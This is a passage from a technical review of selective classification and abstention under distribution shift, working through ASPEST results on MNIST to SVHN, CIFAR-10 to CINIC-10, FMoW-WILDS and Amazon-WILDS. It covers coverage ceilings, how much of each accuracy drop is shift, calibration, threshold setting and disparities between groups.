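Chen and colleagues assume that the annotator is always right, which is less plausible here than on the other three benchmarks. A person can usually read a house number, and an expert or a site visit can settle most questions about land use. But an annotator who doesn't know the reviewer can't tell from "Works well, easy to install" whether the rating was four stars or five.

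In the example with 60% clear reviews, if the model answers those and passes the rest to a person who is always right, the combined accuracy is 97%. But a person who sees only the text can be right on at most 55% of the ambiguous reviews, so the combined accuracy is at most 79%. The model would reach 79% by answering every review itself, so passing the ambiguous ones to a person doesn't improve accuracy.

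Labels bought for retraining have a similar problem. ASPEST simulates a labeller by taking labels from the dataset, so each label is the rating the reviewer gave. An outside labeller would have to guess that rating, and might guess five stars every time. Retraining on these guesses would teach the model how the labeller reads reviews, which may differ from how reviewers rate products. A shop that asked its customers for the true ratings would no longer need a model to predict them.

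Labels can be a poor use of the budget even when they come from the reviewers themselves. A rule that selects the least confident predictions will pick many ambiguous reviews. Further labels may show that 55% of these reviews have five stars, but the rating of the next similar review will be just as uncertain. A label on a clearer review can correct a mistake that the model would otherwise repeat.

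### The smaller version in ASPEST

Chen and colleagues use a target set of 22,500 reviews, 75 from each of 300 reviewers. To save computing time, they turn each review into a list of numbers with a frozen copy of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and train only a small network that predicts the rating from those numbers.

Average accuracy falls from 65.39% on the source to 61.40% on the target. This four-point drop is close to the 2.8-point drop in the full benchmark and much smaller than the 18.1-point gap there between average accuracy and accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. ASPEST's main scores pool all the reviews, so they don't show how the model does for that reviewer.

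The 61.40% is 10.5 points below DistilBERT's average on the full OOD test set. Freezing RoBERTa is probably the main reason, because its features stay general-purpose instead of adapting to star ratings. Many of the errors in ASPEST must therefore be avoidable, since a fine-tuned model makes far fewer. But target labels can change only the small network on top, so if the features don't distinguish mild praise from strong praise, adding labels won't enable the model to do so.

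The labels are also too few to teach the model each reviewer's habits. A budget of 1,000 labels is about three per reviewer. Moreover, a network that receives only text features can link those labels to the same person's other reviews only through similarities in writing style or subject.

Reviews by the same person are not independent, so the standard error of the target accuracy is larger than the 0.3 points or so that 22,500 independent reviews would give. If accuracy varies among these 300 people as much as in the full benchmark, the standard error is about 0.8 points for estimating accuracy on reviewers in general. A comparison of two methods on the same 300 people is less uncertain, because both methods are tested on the same difficult reviewers.

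Measuring abstention for individual reviewers would be harder still. At 20% coverage, the model predicts ratings for an average of only 15 reviews per person. If 80% of those predictions are correct, the standard error of one reviewer's measured accuracy is about ten percentage points. A study of individual reviewers would need more reviews per person or groups of similar reviewers.

### Near misses and rare ratings

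Accuracy counts all wrong ratings equally, so predicting four stars for a five-star review is as bad as predicting one. *The Multilingual Amazon Reviews Corpus*, which introduces a separate dataset, proposes using mean absolute error, the average distance in stars between the predicted and true ratings. Suppose one model is right on 70% of reviews and one star off on the rest, while another is right on 75% but three stars off on the rest. The second has higher accuracy, but its mean absolute error is 0.75 stars, compared with 0.30 for the first.

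Softmax response has the same weakness. A model split evenly between four and five stars has a top probability of 50%, as does one split evenly between one and five. A system with a threshold above 50% abstains on both reviews, even though the first is almost certainly positive and either answer would be close. A shop that only wants to find unhappy customers would not need many of these abstentions.

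The ratings in Amazon-WILDS are also uneven. Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found that low ratings were less common, and that labelling the reviews the model was least confident about brought in more of them, along with more reviews from rare product categories. This raised accuracy over random selection by 1% on average and 2.5% at the 10th percentile. The separate corpus has equal numbers of each rating, so always giving the same answer is right 20% of the time. Always giving the most common rating would do better on Amazon-WILDS, so an accuracy of 61.40% should be compared with that rating's share of the test set.

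### Testing newer language models

Much larger language models may interpret sarcasm, product details and faint praise better than RoBERTa, but they could not tell Ann's and Ben's reviews apart either. As with the image benchmarks, their training data may include parts of the test set. Here it may also include the star ratings, because Amazon displays them next to the reviews.

A cleaner test would use reviews written after the model's training data ends. The model would predict each rating from the review alone, then with several of the reviewer's earlier reviews and ratings added, and then with the same number of rated reviews by other people instead. If accuracy rises much more with the reviewer's own earlier reviews than with other people's, personal rating habits explain much of the error. If the reviewer's own earlier reviews hardly raise accuracy, either the text carries too little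 information about the rating or the model fails to use it.

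## What the drops in accuracy measure

In ASPEST, accuracy falls by 74.7 points from MNIST to SVHN, 19.4 from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, 8.2 on FMoW-WILDS and 4.0 on Amazon-WILDS. Each drop is the difference between one model's accuracy on two test sets. It can occur because the new data are harder for any model or because the model learned rules that fail on the new data, and training on target data can fix only the second problem.

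### Choosing the comparison

Koh and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data. In one of their examples, a model trained to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields is tested on photographs of North American fields. Wheat heads are harder to pick out where the plants grow densely. If the North American fields are denser, the European model will score lower there, but so will a model trained on North American photographs. The shift accounts only for the difference between the two models' scores on the North American photographs.

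They describe five ways to get the in-distribution figure, which they then compare with the source-trained model's accuracy on the target.

| Comparison | Trained on | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | target | target | needs about as many labelled target examples as source ones |
| Mixed-to-test | source and target | target | may understate what a specialist model could reach |
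| Train-to-train | source | source | ignores differences in difficulty |
| Random split | both, shuffled | both, shuffled | ignores differences in difficulty |
| Average against worst group | source | all groups together | confuses hard groups with neglected ones |

None of the official WILDS datasets has enough target data for a test-to-test comparison, so Koh and colleagues use mixed-to-test where they can. Train-to-train is good enough when a dataset has many domains and the training domains are chosen at random, because the training and test sets should then have a similar mix of hard and easy domains.

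A dataset that Koh and colleagues left out of WILDS shows why the control matters. It covers about 500,000 stops by New York police of pedestrians suspected of carrying a weapon, and the model predicts whether the pedestrian had one. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians. Training it only on stops of Black pedestrians, with the training set kept the same size, did not reduce the disparity, so distribution shift was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

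### How much of each drop is shift

With a reference model trained on target data, the drop splits into two parts:

source accuracy − target accuracy = (source accuracy − reference accuracy) + (reference accuracy − target accuracy)

The first bracket measures how much harder the target is, and the second measures the cost of training on the wrong data.

| Benchmark | Source | Reference | Target | Harder target | Shift |
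|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 99.40% | 95.10% | 24.68% | 4.3 points | 70.4 points |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 90.46% | 90.27% | 71.05% | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| FMoW-WILDS, average | 59.7% | 57.4% | 53.0% | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| FMoW-WILDS, worst region | 58.3% | 48.6% | 32.3% | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Amazon-WILDS, average | 74.7% | none | 71.9% | unknown | unknown |

For the digits, the reference is the 2012 network by Sermanet, Chintala and LeCun, trained on SVHN. ASPEST uses a different, small network, which might do worse if it were also trained on SVHN. But even if it reached only 90% accuracy, shift would account for 65 of the 75 points lost.

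The CINIC-10 row is less reliable. Darlow and colleagues report an error of 9.73% for a ResNet-18 trained on CINIC-10, compared with 28.95% for ASPEST's CIFAR-trained ResNet-20, but the ResNet-18 has about forty times as many parameters. It typically reaches about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so CINIC-10 seems to be about five points harder for the same network. If that also holds for the ResNet-20, shift accounts for roughly 14 points of the 19-point drop. The test sets also differ, and any CIFAR-10 images they share hide some of the shift.

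The FMoW comparison is the best of the three because Koh and colleagues kept the network and the number of training images the same. They replaced half of the older training images with images from 2013 onwards. Accuracy on 2017 images rose from 48.1% to 54.3%, while accuracy on the older test images fell by less than a point. One model can therefore handle both periods, and about two thirds of the average drop comes from the shift.

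The worst-region row compares two different regions, Europe on the older images and Africa on the newer ones. For Africa alone, accuracy falls from 69.1% to 32.3%. The mixed model's worst-region accuracy is 48.6%, so it scores at least that in Africa and recovers at least 16 of the 37 points lost. But it was probably also trained on more African images, about 5,300 instead of 1,582 if the newer training images have the same regional mix as the test set. So we can't tell from this experiment whether recent images or African ones made the difference, which someone with a small labelling budget would want to know.

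The 8.2-point drop in ASPEST may also partly reflect which old images were used to measure source accuracy, rather than the passage of time. Chen and colleagues used the ID validation set, on which Koh and colleagues' DenseNet scores 61.2%. The same network scores 59.7% on the ID test set, which covers the same years, so the choice of set may account for about 1.5 points of a drop measured this way.

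Koh and colleagues had too few reviews per person to train a reference model for Amazon-WILDS on the hardest reviewers alone, so nobody knows how much of the official 18.1-point gap comes from reviews that are hard for any model. The 2.8-point average drop for new reviewers is easier to interpret, because random assignment should make their reviews about as hard as those of the reviewers in the training set.

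A mixed-to-test experiment looks possible on Amazon-WILDS. Every reviewer in the OOD test set had at least 150 usable reviews, and the test set uses only 75 from each. That leaves at least 75 per reviewer, or about 100,000 in total, for training a reference model.

### Does "covariate shift" fit?

Covariate shift leaves P(y|x) unchanged, and how well that describes a benchmark affects which repairs are likely to work.

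MNIST to SVHN comes close to covariate shift. A readable 7 has the same correct label in both datasets, even though SVHN has a larger share of 1s. Class frequencies affect the label probabilities only for unreadable digits. If a 1 and a 7 are equally likely to produce a certain blurred stroke, the stroke is a 1 with probability 52% under MNIST's class frequencies and 72% under SVHN's. The term "covariate shift" tells us little about this pair, though, because hardly any image could belong to both datasets, which leaves almost no images on which to compare the two sets of label probabilities.

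The change from CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 is mostly covariate shift. Both datasets are balanced, so class frequencies don't contribute to the drop in accuracy. CINIC-10's deer class also contains cows and goats, which is concept shift, though probably on a small scale.

FMoW-WILDS fits the definition of covariate shift only in part. A new stadium changes the picture along with the label, which covariate shift allows. But if a warehouse becomes a sports hall and keeps its roof, the same picture now has a different label. Regional differences in class shares probably matter more than such conversions, because many buildings are ambiguous from above and their most likely use depends on which uses are common in the region. Adding coordinates to the input would turn some of this into covariate shift, because the model could then learn different probabilities for different places.

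The term is wrong for a single Amazon reviewer, because two people can write nearly the same words and give different ratings, which a change in word frequency can't explain. When all reviewers are pooled, random assignment to the training and test sets leaves hardly any shift, so the 2.8-point drop probably comes from training on only 1,252 reviewers.

### A formula for the split

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, give a formal way to divide a drop between changes in P(x) and changes in P(y|x). Let P be the source and Q the target, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected error on input x in each. Comparing R_P with R_Q makes sense only for inputs that occur in both domains, so they define a shared distribution S. Its density is proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of x in the source and the target.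 The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

- harder familiar inputs: E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P];
- changed labels: E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P];
- unfamiliar inputs: E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q].

E_S, E_P and E_Q are averages over inputs drawn from S, P and Q respectively. The terms for familiar and unfamiliar inputs both measure changes in P(x), and the term for changed labels measures changes in P(y|x).

The densities are unknown in practice, so Cai and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and use its probabilities as weights. Source examples that resemble target examples get more weight, and vice versa. The method needs labelled target examples, but fewer than training a new model would.

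Here is an invented example with three kinds of image.

| Kind of image | Share of source | Share of target | Share of S | Error, source | Error, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 25% | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Cluttered | 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| New | 0% | 50% | 0% | none | 70% |

Error rises from 17.5% to 52.5%. Of that 35-point increase, 4.5 points come from harder familiar inputs, 8 from changed labels and 22.5 from unfamiliar inputs. A labelling budget would therefore be best used on the unfamiliar images. If harder familiar inputs had contributed the most, giving more weight to the cluttered source images might have been enough, without any new labels.

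A large term for changed labels can also mean that the input lacks something important. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, a model predicted from census data whether people had jobs. It was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where they trained it, and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had left out education, which differs between the two states, and the method attributed much of the drop to changed labels. Adding education to the West Virginia data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The missing input could be coordinates for satellite images, or a reviewer's past ratings for Amazon reviews.

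They also applied the method to FMoW-WILDS, using features from a network's second-to-last layer instead of the raw images. Under ordinary training, most of the drop came from the terms for changed inputs. Domain-adversarial training, which encourages a network to produce similar features for source and target images, reduced those terms as intended. But the term for changed labels became much larger, since images with similar features could still have different labels, and target accuracy was no better than with ordinary training.

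This result describes the features of particular networks, so it doesn't prove that the images themselves undergo covariate shift. On MNIST to SVHN, a classifier can separate the two datasets almost perfectly, so the method would have few similar inputs to compare and would attribute nearly the whole drop to unfamiliar inputs.

The formula also works with metadata in place of x. Koh and colleagues' accuracy for each region and Crasto and Rolf's image counts are enough to roughly split the FMoW drop by region, if the ID test set has the same regional mix as the training set. The changed mix of regions then accounts for 1.4 points of the 6.8-point drop, and changes within regions for the other 5.4. The within-region part includes the effects of both new-looking images and changed labels, so the split can't show whether the shift is covariate shift. It does show that correcting the regional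 mix alone would leave most of the average drop.

### Source accuracy as a predictor

A drop may depend much more on the pair of datasets than on the model. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Accuracy on the Line* with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy on a probit scale, which converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. On this scale, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

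When target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy, the models fall close to a straight line on two of the four benchmarks. The line explains 99.1% of the variation in target accuracy among 949 models on CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10, and 98.4% among 162 models on FMoW-WILDS. Different settings, longer training or more source data moved a model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on ImageNet had the same effect on FMoW. The published list of linear fits includes neither MNIST to SVHN nor Amazon-WILDS.

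Models on the same straight line can have different drops in accuracy. Suppose target accuracy is always 0.21 lower than source accuracy on the probit scale. This fits the DenseNet results on FMoW with both full-size and shrunken images, though two points can't establish a line. A model with 50% source accuracy would then get 42% on the target, a drop of 8 points, and a model with 90% would get 86%, a drop of 4. The second model has no special resistance to the shift despite its smaller drop, because any model on the line with the same source accuracy would lose just as much.

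Miller and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both accuracies and checking whether a new method lands above the line. By this standard, CORAL did not improve robustness on FMoW. Its average accuracy was 2.5 points below that of ordinary training on both the older and the newer images, about what a slightly worse ordinary model would get. Landing above the line doesn't prove that a method is better, because a model that sometimes answers at random can land there even though its accuracy has fallen on both domains.

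Where the linear relationship between source and target accuracy holds, a developer can use source accuracy to choose between models without target labels. The relationship does not show whether the chosen model's confidence will separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

The linear relationship between source and target accuracy also fails on some shifts. On the WILDS tissue slides, models with 95% source accuracy range from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also breaks the relationship, but much less if the noise has the same correlations between pixels as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target. I would be wary of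 assuming a linear relationship for Amazon-WILDS, where inconsistent ratings act much like noisy labels.

### Real shifts that do little harm

WILDS includes only shifts that cause large drops in accuracy, so it can't be used to estimate the drop from a typical shift. Koh and colleagues also published results for several real shifts that they left out of the benchmark.

| Shift | Result |
|---|---|
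| Amazon reviews, later years | at most 1.1 points below a model trained on those years |
| Amazon reviews, new product categories | 7.8 points lost on clothing, 2.0 on pet supplies, less or nothing on most others |
| Yelp reviews, later years | at most about 3 points below a model trained on those years |
| Yelp reviews, new reviewers | 70.9% for familiar reviewers, 71.5% for new ones |
| Driving photographs, New York to California | 87.9% to 86.9% |
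| Driving photographs, all hours to non-daytime only | 87.1% to 89.7% |

The driving task only required the model to identify which kinds of object appear in a photograph. Other researchers found larger drops on the same photographs when the model had to locate or outline the objects, so the size of the drop depends on the task as well as the data.

When a model is tested on new product categories, its accuracy on the training categories can be a misleading baseline. Koh and colleagues trained a model on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics. It was 75.4% accurate on new reviews from those categories and 75.2% accurate on clothing reviews. A model trained on clothing reviews was 83.0% accurate on clothing, so the shift lowered accuracy by nearly eight points. The first model was 91.2% accurate on gift cards, far above its accuracy on the training categories, because gift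 card ratings are easier to predict.

Harmless shifts would also be useful for testing abstention, because a benchmark with only harmful shifts can't be used to detect methods that abstain whenever the data look unfamiliar. On the Yelp reviews, the reviewers are new but the model is as accurate as before, so such a method would give people extra work for no benefit.

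## Experiments that abstain without labels from the new domain

An operator who can't get target labels can still let a source-trained model abstain. Koh and colleagues describe the hope that even a model that isn't robust to a shift might stay accurate on the target inputs closest to its training data and abstain on the rest. Chen and colleagues tested this on all four benchmarks by running their source-trained models with a labelling budget of zero.

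### The coverage ceiling

Accuracy at full coverage limits what abstention can achieve, however good the confidence score is. On the ideal curve described earlier, a model with accuracy a that answers a share c of all inputs has a selective accuracy of at most a/c. It can therefore reach a higher target accuracy t only if

c ≤ a/t.

With a perfect ranking, a network reaches this ceiling by accepting every right answer and then adding wrong ones until accuracy falls to t. The MNIST-trained network gets about 6,425 of the 26,032 SVHN images right. At a target of 90%, it could accept those and about 714 wrong answers, together 27.42% of the images.

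The next table compares the ceilings with the coverage that Chen and colleagues measured for softmax response. The last two columns follow from the others if selective accuracy exactly equals the target. The share of correct answers accepted is coverage divided by the ceiling.

| Benchmark | Target accuracy | Accuracy at full coverage | Ceiling | Coverage reached | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
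|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 90% | 24.68% | 27.42% | 0.08% | 0.3% | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 90% | 71.05% | 78.9% | 57.43% | 73% | 20% |
| FMoW-WILDS | 70% | 38.01% | 54.3% | 32.39% | 60% | 16% |
| Amazon-WILDS | 80% | 61.40% | 76.8% | 26.79% | 35% | 14% |

The targets differ, so the coverages in different rows are not directly comparable. The CINIC-10 figure is probably too high, because the target sample may include images the network trained on.

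### Too few right answers, or a poor ranking

Having too few right answers puts the ceiling on coverage below 100%, and ranking the answers badly puts the result below that ceiling. On FMoW-WILDS, the shortage of right answers lowers coverage by 46 points and poor ranking lowers it by another 22. On Amazon-WILDS, the shortage lowers it by 23 points and poor ranking by another 50. A better confidence score can recover only the points lost to ranking.

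Low accuracy also makes the ranking's job harder. To reach the target, a model has to accept its right answers more often than its wrong ones by a factor of at least

t(1 − a) / ((1 − t)a).

To reach the target accuracy, a network must accept right answers at 2.5 times the rate of wrong ones on Amazon-WILDS, 3.7 times on CINIC-10, 3.8 times on FMoW-WILDS and 27 times on SVHN. Suppose the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres one standard deviation apart. A right answer then outranks a wrong one 76% of the time. At the 90% target, this respectable ranking would give 33% coverage with the CIFAR-trained network's accuracy, but only 0.16% with the MNIST-trained network's.

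The 0.08% on SVHN corresponds to about 21 images, at least 90% of them classified correctly. If the images were ranked at random, the first 21 would almost never be this accurate, because only a quarter of all the network's answers are right. The network's confidence therefore contains some information, but far too little for a model that is wrong three times out of four.

On Amazon-WILDS, the ceiling may be too high, because ambiguous reviews make a perfect ranking impossible. In the earlier invented example with 60% clear reviews, the ceiling at a target of 90% is 88% coverage, but no score based on the text could exceed 69%.

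Rabanser and Papernot avoid this problem by instead measuring ranking error against an ideal that orders inputs by the true probability that the model's answer is right. The ranking error at a given coverage is the accuracy of the best possible set of accepted inputs minus the accuracy of the set the model accepts. Ambiguous reviews then don't add to the ranking error, but nobody knows the true probabilities for Amazon-WILDS.

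Results from a stronger model suggest how much improvement is possible. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) tested LISA, then the top method on the WILDS leaderboard for this dataset, on the full ID and OOD test sets combined. With softmax response, the error rate among accepted reviews averaged 6.7% over all coverages up to 50%. Chen and colleagues' network can keep its error rate to 20% only up to 27% coverage. About a third of the reviews in the combined set come from familiar reviewers, but the average error on those reviewers alone was 5.1%, so the mixture can't explain most of the difference. Ambiguous ratings can't explain it either, because both models face the same kind of reviews. The frozen language features that Chen and colleagues used are a more likely cause.

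### What ensembles add

Chen and colleagues also ran deep ensembles of five networks with no target labels.

| Benchmark | Ensemble accuracy | Ceiling | Ensemble coverage | Softmax response coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to SVHN | 26.87% | 29.9% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 | 71.33% | 79.3% | 56.64% | 57.43% |
| FMoW-WILDS | 41.08% | 58.7% | 37.58% | 32.39% |
| Amazon-WILDS | 63.89% | 79.9% | 35.81% | 26.79% |

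The ensemble raised coverage on the two WILDS datasets and changed little on the other two. Part of the gain comes from its higher accuracy. If the FMoW ensemble had accepted the same share of its correct answers as the single network, its coverage would have been 35.0%, so about half of the five-point gain comes from accuracy and half from ranking. By the same calculation, about one point of the nine-point gain on Amazon-WILDS comes from accuracy and eight from ranking.

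These ensembles are weaker than the usual kind. Networks in a standard deep ensemble start from different random weights, so they tend to make different mistakes, and an input on which they disagree gets low confidence. Chen and colleagues start all five from the same source-trained network and train each for 1,000 more steps on source data in a different random order. This saves a lot of computing, but they acknowledge that separate starting points might work better. The MNIST result is unsurprising, because five copies of a network that treats bright pixels as ink will probably predict the same wrong digit.

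The extra training also confounds the comparison. The single network doesn't get the 1,000 additional steps, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from them and how much from averaging.

### Calibration and ranking

Chen and colleagues attribute much of the trouble under shift to overconfidence, citing work by Ovadia and others from 2019 that found model confidence poorly calibrated on shifted data. But a model can be overconfident and still rank its answers well. Suppose the target inputs fall into three groups of equal size:

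| Reported confidence | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 95% |
| 95% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% |

The model is overconfident on every group but ranks the groups correctly, so its AUACC is as good as if it had reported the true accuracies. The overconfidence does harm when an operator uses the source data to set a threshold. If confidence was accurate on that data, an operator who wants every accepted answer to have at least a 90% chance of being right will set the threshold at 90%. On the target, the model then answers everything and is right 75% of the time.

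Recalibration would fix the threshold in this example without changing the ranking. With three or more classes, however, temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, can change the ranking too. It multiplies all the logits (the raw class scores that softmax turns into probabilities) by the same number. Suppose image A's top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 5, while image B's exceeds both of the others by 1.5. Softmax response gives A 73% and B 69%. Doubling all the logits gives A 88% and B 91%, so B now ranks first, although neither prediction has changed.

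Liang and colleagues object to softmax response because a researcher could make it look better or worse just by rescaling the logits, and no scale is the natural one. They propose the logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits, because rescaling can't change how it ranks inputs. They compared several scores on fixed, trained classifiers. The table shows the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all coverages, so lower is better.

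| Confidence score | Amazon, familiar reviewers | Amazon, familiar and new reviewers | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, clean and corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 12.3% | 14.0% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Logit margin | 12.5% | 14.2% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Distance to nearest known examples | 18.2% | 20.1% | 4.6% | 6.8% |
| ViM, a test for unusual features | 15.0% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 10.4% |

The logit margin was clearly better than softmax response on ImageNet and about the same on the reviews. Its advantage on ImageNet was largest among the most confident answers. On the clean and corrupted images together, the average error over coverages up to 10% was 4.5% for softmax response and 0.2% for the logit margin. Softmax response therefore ranked many wrong answers among the most confident, while the logit margin, computed from the same logits, ranked them lower.

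*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) provides similar evidence. Of 84 ImageNet classifiers, 58 gained considerably from replacing softmax response with another score computed from the same trained network. After the replacement, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined its performance with abstention. Chen and colleagues use only the top probability, from one network or averaged over several. Adding a margin score to their baselines would take little extra computation, though the Amazon result is a reason not to expect a large improvement.

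The bottom two scores in the table come from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. These scores did badly on the reviews because an unfamiliar review isn't necessarily hard to classify. A new reviewer can describe a blender in unusual words and still make a one-star rating obvious.

### Training a model to be less sure

Another approach changes the training instead of the score. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, teach a model to be unsure about inputs that resemble its own past mistakes:

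1. Train the classifier on source data as usual.
2. Run it on held-out source data and separate its right answers from its wrong ones.
3. Train further on the original data and the examples it got right, while pushing its predictions on the misclassified examples towards equal probability for every class.

Choi and colleagues' method requires no target data. They report a 2.3% improvement over six other approaches across four shifted datasets. On three of the four, it also ranked right answers above wrong ones better than an ensemble of five models did, with about a fifth of the computation.

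The method depends on source mistakes resembling target mistakes, because Choi and colleagues' theory requires the examples used to lower confidence to include ones like those the model will later get wrong. MNIST would be a poor source. A network with 99.40% accuracy misclassifies about 60 of the 10,000 test digits, and a badly written 4 has little in common with a photographed house number. Choi and colleagues found that a set about a tenth the size of the training data was enough, which for MNIST would be 6,000 digits. FMoW-WILDS looks more promising, because Chen and colleagues' network misclassifies about 6,200 images in the ID validation set, and it probably confuses some of the same building types in later years.

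To detect inputs from unknown classes, Choi and colleagues use a variant that lowers confidence on unlabelled target data. Ordinary training on source examples cancels this effect for target inputs that resemble them. Hardly any SVHN images do, so the variant would probably lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike. The lower confidence would be a good sign that the data have changed, but it would help little in choosing which digit predictions to accept.

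Training history can also supply a confidence score. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022), which is also a chapter of the thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), describes a method that saves copies of the network during training and abstains on a new input if the later copies disagree too often with the final prediction. The method works with any network whose intermediate copies are available, and the thesis reports better trade-offs between accuracy and coverage than earlier methods on standard abstention benchmarks. Under a large shift, it has the same weakness as an ensemble started from one network, because a rule learned early and kept throughout training produces stable predictions whether or not it works on the new data.

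A method that works well on one domain shift may not work well on another. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) tested methods that represent uncertainty about a network's weights on six WILDS datasets, including FMoW and Amazon. The Laplace approximation, one of these methods, was very well calibrated on wildlife photographs but underperformed on FMoW.

### Setting the threshold

Chen and colleagues used labels from the new domain to find the threshold for each coverage above. Without those labels, an operator would most obviously choose the lowest threshold that meets the target on source validation data.

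For two of the benchmarks, the published accuracies are enough to work out the result. The MNIST-trained network is 99.40% accurate on MNIST without abstaining, so a 90% accuracy target on source data requires no threshold. The network would classify every SVHN image and get 24.68% right. The CIFAR-trained network's source accuracy of 90.46% also exceeds the target, so it would classify every CINIC-10 image, with 71.05% accuracy. Using only source data, the operator could not find the threshold that gives the 57.43% coverage in the first table. On FMoW-WILDS and Amazon-WILDS, source accuracy is below 90%, so the operator would set a threshold, but Chen and colleagues don't report where it would fall or how well it would work.

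A coverage target is much easier to meet than an accuracy target. Koh and colleagues note that abstention rates are hard to maintain under shift, which matters if only a few people are available to handle the deferred cases. However, an operator who has a whole batch of unlabelled inputs can sort them by confidence and let the model answer, for example, the top 60%. This fixes the number of deferred cases, but the accuracy of the model's answers remains unknown.

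Several methods estimate target accuracy from unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proposes average thresholded confidence. This method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source validation examples above it equals source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target examples above the same threshold. For the CIFAR-trained network, 90.46% of the CIFAR-10 test images would lie above the threshold, and the estimate would be correct if 71.05% of the CINIC-10 images did. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses this method as a baseline, along with simpler ones. One of these averages the model's top probabilities, so it overestimates accuracy whenever the model is overconfident on average.

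An estimate of overall accuracy gives an upper limit on coverage, but it isn't enough to find the right threshold. If the estimate for a batch of house numbers is 25%, then 90% accuracy is impossible beyond 28% coverage, so the operator can stop accepting predictions at that point.

No such estimate can be reliable for every possible shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* explains that, without some assumption about the shift, we can't determine the target labels even if we know the source data and the target inputs perfectly. For example, if one group of Amazon customers rated like Ann in the earlier example and another like Ben, the two groups could write identical reviews and the model could still be more accurate on one group than on the other.

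Much of the recent theory concerns conformal prediction, in which a model outputs a set of classes that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that this guarantee requires no target labels if the sets don't have to be useful, because a set containing every class is always valid. The equivalent for a selective classifier is to abstain on everything. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyses the common practice of using the model's own predictions on target data as labels. The resulting guarantee is weaker than the stated one and depends on the size of the shift and how well the model does on source data. The simplest form of this practice would be useless for a selective classifier, because every prediction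 would match its label and the measured accuracy would be 100% at any threshold.

*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) directly tests thresholds set on source data, though on language model decisions rather than these benchmarks. It applies rules that certify, with a stated probability, that the error rate among accepted answers on source data stays below a limit. With a 5% limit, the rules that used only source data could not certify any threshold in most runs, and their average coverage on shifted inputs was 0.0% for the smaller of two models and 1.4% for the larger. With a 10% limit, one uncertainty-based rule answered 37.9% of the shifted inputs with an average error rate of 6.4%, but it exceeded the limit in 5 of 27 tests. A conformal method answered 53.6% and 73.8% of the shifted inputs on the two models, with error rates of 24.5% and 12.1%. Conformal prediction controls how often the prediction set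 contains the right class over all inputs, not the error rate among the answers given.

A small random sample of labels would resolve much of this uncertainty. If accuracy among accepted answers is about 90%, checking 100 of them gives a standard error of three percentage points, and checking 900 reduces it to one point. The sample has to be random, because choosing difficult inputs would underestimate the model's accuracy.

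### Unequal effects on groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while making a model less reliable for some groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) calls this an insidious failure, because average accuracy doesn't show it. In the invented example below, the model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold.

| Group | Inputs | Accuracy without abstention | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy with abstention |
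|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 80% | 450 | 45 | 91% |
| Minority | 100 | 50% | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 77% | 460 | 65 | 88% |

Overall accuracy rises by 11 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 58. The minority group does worse because the model is most confident about that group when it is wrong. This can happen when a model relies on a shortcut that works for the majority, such as recognising a school by a kind of sports field that is common only in some countries.

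Accuracy without abstention is a strong indicator of how large the disparity will be, according to a summary of this work in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023). The factor given earlier helps explain why. On FMoW-WILDS, Koh and colleagues' larger-image model is 32.3% accurate in Africa and 55.7% elsewhere. To reach 70% selective accuracy, it would have to be 4.9 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one in Africa, but only 1.9 times as likely elsewhere. For the Amazon reviewer on whom the standard model is 12% accurate, the model would need a factor of 29 to reach 80%.

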